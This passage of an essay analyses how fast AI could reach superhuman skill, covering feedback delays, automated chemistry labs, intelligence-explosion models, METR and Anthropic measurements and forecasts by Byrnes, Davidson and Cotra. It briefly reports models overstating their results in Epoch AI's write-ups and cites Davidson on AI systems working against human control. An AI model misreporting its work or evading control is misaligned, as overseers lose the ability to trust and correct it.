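| Digital | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with slow steps | 1, or 20 for a slow step | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
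| Physical | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with slow steps | 100, or 500 for a slow step | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The digital and physical speedups are higher than 6.2 because productive hypotheses were much rarer than one in 20. The agents confirmed only about ten of roughly a thousand. The slow steps reduce the advantage of intelligence because both agents have to wait for them. In the digital scenario, they add about 41 units to the perfect chooser's time, roughly the length of two slow steps.

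Even a perfect chooser takes 902 units in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. It runs about nine tests in both, so almost all of the gap comes from Luuk's decision to make a physical test 100 times longer. The simulation shows that once an agent chooses well, the time it takes depends almost entirely on the length of the tests. Raising *b* from 0.9 to 1 makes the agent only 2% to 12% faster. The simulation doesn't show how slow physical science is, because Luuk chose the length of the tests.

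The ceiling of 9 depends on the weaker agent's *b*, which nobody has measured for human scientists. A *b* of 0.5 would lower the ceiling to 1.8, and a *b* of 0.01 would raise it to 90. Luuk also tried an agent with a *b* of 0.0009, and the smart agent beat it by a factor of up to 82. If human scientists overlook as many good ideas as Amodei thinks, their *b* may be quite low in some fields.

Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. Luuk argues that a superintelligence that invented a faster kind of test would first have to validate it with slow experiments, but accepts that later tests could then be much quicker. In the physical scenario, an agent might spend 300 units developing a test that takes 10 units instead of 100. Its nine tests would then take 90 units, for a total of 390 instead of about 900.

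The simulation also has the agent run all its tests in sequence, even when they don't depend on each other. Luuk argues that parallel tests produce more results without shortening the wait for a decisive one. That is often true, but if the agent's nine tests fell into three groups, each relying only on the results of the group before, it could finish in three rounds and 300 units.

Parallel tests would help the weak agent as well. If one hypothesis in 20 is productive, a random batch of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one productive hypothesis. A laboratory with enough robots can therefore make up for a lot of poor judgement, so intelligence would be less of an advantage than the table suggests.

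### Rounds and delays

With enough parallel tests, learning time falls to the minimum in the earlier formula, which is the number of successive rounds multiplied by the feedback delay. A round includes every test that a researcher can usefully run before seeing the results. The delays below are rough examples.

| Feedback delay | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes (a reaction in a droplet) | 18 minutes | 1 hour |
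| 1 week (a batch of cell cultures) | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 3 months (an animal experiment) | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 3 years (a clinical trial) | 9 years | 30 years |

Better reasoning would save under an hour in the top row and 21 years in the bottom row, but the bottom row would still take nine years. Many AI research experiments run entirely on computers and can have delays closer to those at the top of the table.

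Researchers can shorten the delay if they find an early sign that predicts the final result, but such signs can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. An AI might find better signs, but someone would still have to compare them with real outcomes, which would mean waiting out the full delay at least once unless old records contained those outcomes.

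In a recent chemistry project, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, an AI system from the company Molecule.one that plans experiments for an automated laboratory. They tried to improve a reaction that chemists use to make drug-like molecules, but which often produces little of the desired compound. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant. Maria ran 10,080 small reactions in two rounds, and GPT-5.4 used the results of the first to propose the second. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that the average yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction makes, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of ingredients and got higher yields for 11.

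A chemist running ten reactions every day would need almost three years to do as many, and would go through far more than two rounds if they changed the recipe after each day's results. It's hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5.4's judgement and how much from the robots' capacity, since trying thousands of combinations at once reduces the need to choose well.

In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one used Gemini 4 Argon and Maria to look for a new reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026) reports that they started on 2 October and that the AI systems produced an idea within three days. On 12 October the systems planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists then checked and adjusted the plan.

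Nearly all the experiments failed. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, chemists discovered afterwards that two ingredients in almost every mixture were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had noticed. One experiment that left out one of the two had worked. The team replaced that ingredient for the next round, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round they ran seven reactions, each in a single container, and six worked. By 1 November they had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

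The planning took only half an hour, but the three rounds took about 20 days. People spent some of that time checking plans and results, so a more automated laboratory could probably have finished sooner. A better chemist, human or artificial, might have spotted the incompatible ingredients and avoided most of the first round, but would still have had to make the compound to show that the reaction worked.

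## Whether AI research can speed up without outside experience

AI research involves much less waiting than chemistry or medicine. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and a program can score much of it, for example by timing a training run or measuring a new model's error. A successful project can also produce a better learner, which can help with the next project.

The first AGI could therefore start a rapid acceleration even if it were bad at negotiation and plumbing. If it were good at AI research, it could improve its own learning ability first and then pick up other skills with less practice. A computer can measure even sample efficiency, so automated researchers could run thousands of tests like Kim and colleagues' experiments, which used 200 million tokens, without anyone collecting new data.

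### The loop and what could slow it

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how automating AI research could lead to a software intelligence explosion. AI systems that do research help develop better AI software, which makes the automated workforce larger and more capable, and the cycle repeats. Better chips could drive a similar loop, but chip factories take years to build, while a developer can deploy an improved model almost immediately.

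AI could do the work of millions of researchers, whereas leading developers now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers to free up its computers.

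Even millions of researchers might not speed up AI progress for long. Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could slow it down. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and new models need data. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Other steps simply take time, especially training a new model.

### Returns to research effort

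Chan and colleagues model the first friction with an equation that economists use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The constant λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

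Whether progress accelerates depends on *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of research effort eventually produces *r* doublings of software quality. If *r* is above 1, doubling the workforce improves the software enough to more than double the workforce again, so progress accelerates, while if *r* is below 1, progress slows.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next one takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

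This forecast is very sensitive to *r*. The table below uses the same equation and the same first doubling, with β set to 1.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Total software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | never | – |
| 1.0 | the same | never | – |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 320-fold |
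| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 9 months | 13-fold |

An *r* of 1.2 is above the threshold, but software would have to become 100,000 times better before progress was ten times faster, and it might reach physical limits first. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because of such limits.

On these data, *r* could easily be below 1 from the start. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

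The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers in large groups duplicate some of each other's work. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years as the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from better computers. Chan and colleagues say that this could make *r* too high. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. But both constants come from the same historical data, so a better estimate might lower them together. Halving both would leave *r* at about 1.4 but lengthen the 17 months to more than two and a half years.

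Estimates of *r* could also be wrong in the opposite direction. Most leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have recently been large. They also count researchers without adjusting for quality, even though one brilliant researcher may achieve something that a thousand mediocre ones can't.

### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on roughly the computers that developers already own. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They combined computing power *K* and research labour *L* into a single quantity, effective research effort:

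*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much computing power matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose computing power and labour have equal weight, and a developer gets 100 times more researchers but no more computers.

| σ | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
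| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| close to 0 | almost none |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 using total research computing power. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

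If the first figure is right, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by designing better experiments, but if the second is right, they would soon run out of useful work. In that case, progress could explode only if each discovery made the next one easier, and human researchers could then have set off the explosion without AI.

The second figure rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments never changes, so the data can't show the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

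Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as they did in the planning of Chinchilla. But forecasts from small experiments get less accurate as the gap in size grows, and some methods that improve small models don't improve large ones. Automated researchers could find better ways to predict large-scale results, but someone would have to train at least a few large models to confirm that a new forecasting method works.

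### Data and training time

Automated researchers need experimental results to get better at research, and they can produce these themselves by running more experiments. They also need training data for the models they develop. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028, and doubt that people can write useful examples for a model that is already better than they are.

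Models can learn from their own checked attempts at AI research, as they can in mathematics and programming, so a loop in which they only get better at AI research may need little outside data. A model learning medicine would still need some. Automated researchers could greatly reduce the number of patients whose records it has to study, but someone would have to treat those patients and keep the records.

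Training time is a more immediate obstacle. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In their 17-month forecast, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. New ideas would therefore arrive faster than developers could train models that use them.

This would slow the loop but not necessarily stop it, since each new model could incorporate several doublings' worth of ideas. If the automated workforce improved once every three months instead of continuously, then with the same constants, progress would become ten times faster after about 27 months instead of 17. If it improved every six months, this would take about three years. The real delay would be somewhat longer, because a new model uses the methods researchers knew when its training began.

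Developers have several ways to avoid full retraining. They can keep improving one base model through post-training, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. They can give it better tools or memory, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3. They can also make an existing model cheaper to run, which immediately enlarges the automated workforce.

More efficient training shortens training runs. If efficiency doubles three times, a run that took three months would take about 11 days to produce an equally good model. Developers usually use the savings to train a stronger model instead, but in a fast-moving loop they might prefer several short runs to one long one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of these methods can go.

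### How much of the research AI already does

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress towards automated research. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them. METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

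Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and are now up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, models will reach projects that take a person three months, or about 500 working hours, in early 2028.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgement, and the models did worse. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

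AI agents have much shorter time horizons on everyday research at OpenAI than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents can finish real research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

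A 50% horizon of perhaps three hours is far below 27. Part of the difference arises because METR's human testers are new to each project and need time to learn it. METR warns that a person who already knows the project would finish sooner. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas an OpenAI researcher's request might depend on something discussed in a meeting last week.

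Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. Even so, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they can handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months, which is very fast by ordinary standards.

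Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. But the company's progress may depend mostly on a few difficult decisions in the other 74%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and did about 15 interviews. It estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

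METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. The test scores favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

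Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up competitors. thezvi also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows up clearly only when the unreleased models are included. People who look only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump.

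Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. Those using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. But a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company are compatible, because projects also contain work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes

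1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/12]

times as fast. With *s* at one half, the answer is 1.85. An infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2 unless it also took over some of the other half.

This is the third of Chan and colleagues' frictions, hard-to-automate tasks. They cite a theoretical model in which progress explodes despite such tasks if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. Nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

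Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, which she calls a naive extrapolation. The calculation in effect assumes that *r* is well above 1, which a single doubling of the pace at one company can't establish. The doubling does show that AI can speed up AI research substantially while people still direct most of it.

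### Improving a method and inventing one

Models are very good at making existing programs faster. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (Tom's Hardware).

Models have had much less success improving code that experts have already optimised. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and in two years they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six models one of the latest versions of the code and up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, while others made no improvement. Human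 contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1%. Stronger models have come out since, but the contrast with Anthropic's test illustrates diminishing returns, since a fiftyfold gain is possible only when the original code is slow.

Epoch AI tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to come up with a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

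In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers read both results and rejected them.

These studies cover only two questions and one training method, and developers' internal models are stronger than the ones tested. Still, the failures were similar. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but they didn't find the right idea or recognise that their evidence was too weak. An automated workforce with these faults could tune a known method very quickly but still depend on people to come up with the next method.

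### Patel's change of mind and Lambert's doubts

In June 2026, Patel still saw models' need for large amounts of data as a fundamental weakness. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

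Much of this change came from watching AI solve famous mathematical problems. Patel concedes that models are better at proving or disproving a given statement than at developing new theories. But he argues that mathematicians care a lot about theories, while AI developers mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter. A tireless system that tries one well-defined idea after another and combines ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

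Patel changed his premise about where the data for AI research has to come from. He had argued that developers must pay people to provide examples of each skill, and that for many skills these examples don't exist. But AI research can generate its own examples, because a computer can try an idea and measure the result. Models could then become excellent at AI research while remaining poor learners, as they did in mathematics. They might even discover the more efficient way of learning that they lack. This argument doesn't assume that today's models need less data than Patel thought in June.

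Checking an idea takes much longer in AI research than in mathematics, though. A small training experiment may take hours, and its result might not hold for a large model. Patel's comparison is therefore most convincing if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine. If better data produced most past progress, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* concluded, better training algorithms alone may produce less progress than Patel hopes. Automated researchers would also have to find, filter and create data.

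Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts part of Patel's forecast. He expects that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He also thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to automate research into the architecture and training data of the current class of models within two or three years. Speed and cost are easy to measure, so agents can keep improving them until the chips are working close to their limits.

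Lambert doubts that easier engineering will fundamentally change the models. Cheaper experiments will help researchers try new ideas, but someone still has to have good ones, and he expects ideas to become more valuable as engineering gets easier. He thinks models may not become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and programming.

Patel's best reply is the history of the transformer. Before it was invented in 2017, many researchers knew about attention, its central mechanism, which lets a network pass information between distant parts of a text. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If the most important advance of the past decade was a new combination of known parts, a long search through such combinations might find the next one.

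Researchers in 2015 could have combined hundreds of known techniques, and most of the combinations would have failed. To find the ones that worked, they would have needed either enough computing power to try a large share of them at a useful scale or a good sense of which to try first. Epoch's experiment comes closest to testing this directly, and its results support Lambert's view for now. METR's findings at Anthropic support Patel's view on speed, but they measure progress on well-specified tasks, where Lambert also expects rapid gains.

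### Whether research taste needs long experience

Researchers call the sense of which ideas are worth trying "taste". They usually develop it over years, by choosing projects and finding out much later which ones were a waste of time. The two NanoGPT contributors whom METR interviewed said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If an AI has to learn taste at the same pace, AI research still depends on experience that takes years to gain.

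Existing tests give conflicting results on how much taste models have. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little ability to pick the better proposal. In a rerun that November, newer models scored near or below chance.

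However, Chan and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted the results of AI experiments more accurately than human experts in some situations. That study compared predictions with the experiments' actual results, whereas *TASTE* treats the answer experts prefer as correct, even though the experts may be wrong.

A model can get a lot of practice at judging small experiments. A person who sees the results of ten experiments a week will see about 20,000 in a 40-year career. A developer that can run 10,000 small, hour-long experiments at once can produce that many results in two hours. It also has years of internal records, including unpublished failures. The developer can hide the results, ask a model to predict them, and train the model on its mistakes. An AI could therefore acquire taste in small experiments quickly, and would mainly need computing power to do so.

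Decisions about the largest training runs provide much less practice. A company might train only a few models of that size each year, and it can't repeat a three-month run for every method it rejected. Even its most experienced researchers have seen perhaps a few dozen such runs. An AI could study the records of all of them, and it might not need exceptional judgement to match people who have learned from so few examples.

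The hardest part of AI research to practise is choosing what to work on. An experiment showing that one method has a lower error than another doesn't show that the error was the right thing to measure. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed for them, and an automated research programme that relied on a bad evaluation would optimise for the wrong thing. People often learn that they have been measuring the wrong thing only when a model with excellent scores disappoints users outside the data centre.

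## How long from a first general system to superhuman skill in most fields

Outside the data centre, a learner must accumulate enough hours of experience and wait for successive rounds of feedback. Whichever takes longer determines how long it needs to learn.

### The two limits together

Twenty successive rounds take 20 hours if each lasts an hour, and 20 years if each lasts a year. The table below also accounts for the hours of experience needed, using invented numbers. It assumes that in each field an AI needs a million hours of experience and 20 rounds to pass the best people, and that 10,000 copies practise day and night at human speed. It also assumes that a tenth of each copy's experience in programming is new and useful to the others, but only a hundredth in the other two fields, where more of the work is repetitive, local or confidential.

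| | Programming | Office work | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback delay | 1 hour | 1 month | 1 year |
| Time to gather the hours | 6 weeks | 14 months | 14 months |
| Time for 20 rounds | 20 hours | 20 months | 20 years |
| **Time to pass the best people** | **6 weeks** | **20 months** | **20 years** |
| If the AI needs a tenth of the hours | 4 days | 20 months | 20 years |
| If it also needs only 5 rounds | 4 days | 5 months | 5 years |

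Progress in programming is limited mainly by the hours of practice needed, so greater sample efficiency, more copies and faster chips all help. But some programming skills depend on feedback that takes much longer to arrive. A test can show within seconds that a program works, but a team may need two years to find out that its design is hard to change.

The delay before an office worker gets feedback varies even more. A customer may answer an email within the hour, while a manager may need a year to judge whether a new employee was a good choice. If the average delay is a month, an AI that learns more from each result, and so needs fewer rounds of feedback, saves more than a year. Needing less data saves no time if the number of rounds stays the same.

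Most of the time in drug development goes to waiting for results, and a year per round is short because one clinical trial can take three years. Better learning helps only if it leads to fewer rounds or to an early sign that predicts the final result.

The figure of 20 years is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Drug companies have records of thousands of past trials, which an AI could study without waiting for the results. Human experts also have to wait for new trials, and someone who waits three years for each one can see at most 13 successive results in a 40-year career. An AI could therefore become better than any person at choosing drugs long before it had run 20 rounds of its own, although nobody could be sure until trials had tested some of its choices.

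### A learner like the human brain

The shortest forecasts assume a learner that needs little experience of any kind. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues for one such forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence and expects a different kind of AI to do so, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning method, and that this method must be fairly simple because its description fits in the genome. The method enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, even though evolution had prepared them for none of these. A program that learned the same way could work out how to do industrial design or control a robot without anyone developing a special version for the task.

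Byrnes expects a brain-like system to improve suddenly because it would not start by imitating people. Imitation makes language models useful early but, in his view, keeps them close to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go, and would look unimpressive for most of that time. Once it could reach human level on its own, a little more research and training would take it past that level. Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would need at most 30 person-years of research and take between zero and two years. This step would not depend on AI doing AI research, though such research could shorten it.

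He estimates that training such a system from random weights to the level of a human adult would take perhaps two weeks on about ten data-centre chips. He assumes that it would learn at least 100 times faster than a person, because it would compute faster and many copies would learn in parallel. At exactly 100 times human speed, 18 years of learning would take about nine weeks, so finishing in two weeks would require about 470 times human speed.

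The resulting system would not know everything. Byrnes imagines asking it about cryptocurrency, which its training had not covered. In his example, it would spend a day reading and trying out the code, and would then understand the subject better than any expert. The example suits his argument because nearly everything about cryptocurrency is in text and code. A day's study would help less with running a vineyard, where each harvest takes a year.

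One reader argued in a comment on the essay that the rise would be smoother. The first versions of the new method would be incomplete and inefficient, but developers with large data centres would run them anyway. Developers would also train these systems to imitate human text, or combine them with language models, to get useful results sooner. The new systems would then pass through many levels of usefulness. Go programs developed in this order. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and a year later AlphaGo Zero learned without them.

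The reader also estimated the length of the climb. In Go, ten times more computing power raised AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, so the climb takes roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI in general, the reader expected a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same climb would then take

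10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times more

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. With that growth, going from a first general system to superhuman skill in most fields would take one and a half to two and a half years at AlphaZero's rate and more than four and a half at the slower one. Automated AI research could shorten both times.

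Byrnes is right that an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time even when the reward for finding it is large. But the mathematics of 2026 is evidence against his view that imitation limits language models to roughly what people already know. The reader's argument about early versions also seems strong, because developers now have far more computing power than Byrnes thinks necessary and would have good reason to try a promising method before it was efficient.

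### A forecast from computing power

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy took nearly the opposite approach. It assumed that developers would reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing methods, and measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In its simplest form, the calculation was

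takeoff time = gap in effective compute / growth in effective compute per year

Davidson guessed that the second system would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. Human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last 4/0.5 = 8 years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks raised this to 12 years. Letting AI do a growing share of the research brought it down to 5 years, and allowing for uncertainty about all the inputs gave a median of about 3 years.

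His own probabilities depended heavily on how much computing it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020.

| Length of takeoff | AGI needs about 10^36 operations | AGI needs about 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI needs less computing, the gap between the first general system and one with superhuman skill in most fields is likely to be smaller. Developers could also close much of that gap quickly by buying a larger share of the chips that already exist.

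Davidson found evidence for both a small gap and a large one. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, so a modest increase in size might take a system from doing some human tasks to doing all of them. But AI might automate the first 20% of tasks by using particular strengths, such as a huge memory and plenty of practice on tasks that are easy to check, and still be far from automating the rest. The uneven abilities of models in 2026 fit a large gap better.

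He also thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. AGI would increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, and the efficiency of algorithms was already doubling about once a year.

The model includes software and computing power but not data or training environments, an important limitation that Davidson listed. It therefore assumes that suitable experience will be available whenever the computing power is. That was a reasonable simplification for mathematics and programming, but in a field like drug development, a developer who multiplies computing power by 10,000 still has the same number of completed trials to learn from.

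### Capabilities and their effects

Davidson distinguished a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Capabilities are what AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable, while impact is what changes as they actually use it. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but thought people would take about ten years to use it for nearly all of them, provided it did what its developers intended. New technologies usually spread slowly, workers would resist replacement, and most people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions.

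Impact could also arrive suddenly. A company might keep its best systems for its own research, then release them all at once when further research was no longer worthwhile. Very capable systems might find legitimate ways around some obstacles, for example by persuading regulators with good evidence. If AI systems were working against human control, Davidson expected their impact to grow faster than their capabilities, because they would stop waiting for permission.

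The distinction between capabilities and impact is less clear for an AI that has to learn on the job. A hospital that won't let an AI treat patients also keeps it from learning which of its treatments work, so slow adoption delays its capabilities as well as its impact. In fields where AI can practise in a simulation or learn from old records, capabilities can develop years before they are used.

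### Waiting for factories and robots

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, each calendar year then brought.

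Cotra describes two views. On the fast view, AI research accelerates by itself and produces a vastly superhuman system within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then advances by centuries in weeks or months. On the slow view, AI can't keep accelerating its own progress until machines also do the physical work behind it, from mining quartz to making chips and running power stations. Acceleration is more gradual and people can see it coming, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all.

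She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker version of it. This makes the takeoffs they predict look longer, because they are measured from a less capable system.

Estimates of how quickly machines could take over the physical work differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

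Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor, so smarter AI could quickly make them useful. Lee thinks their hands are much worse than human hands and that they break down too often. He points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that already worked well six years earlier but still weren't everywhere. Even with a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to build 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. A company that made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year would need more than 13 years to build 100 million, which is consistent with his estimate.

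They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings keep a particular machine working would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general learner could work out the rest using textbooks and trial and error.

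Superintelligence doesn't require this degree of independence. People could keep running mines and factories while AI surpassed them at cognitive work, and an AI could direct human workers through earpieces, as Lee and Cotra both accept in principle. The slow view therefore depends on whether better software alone can take AI from human level to superintelligence on existing chips. If it can't, the speed of construction matters more than the speed of learning.

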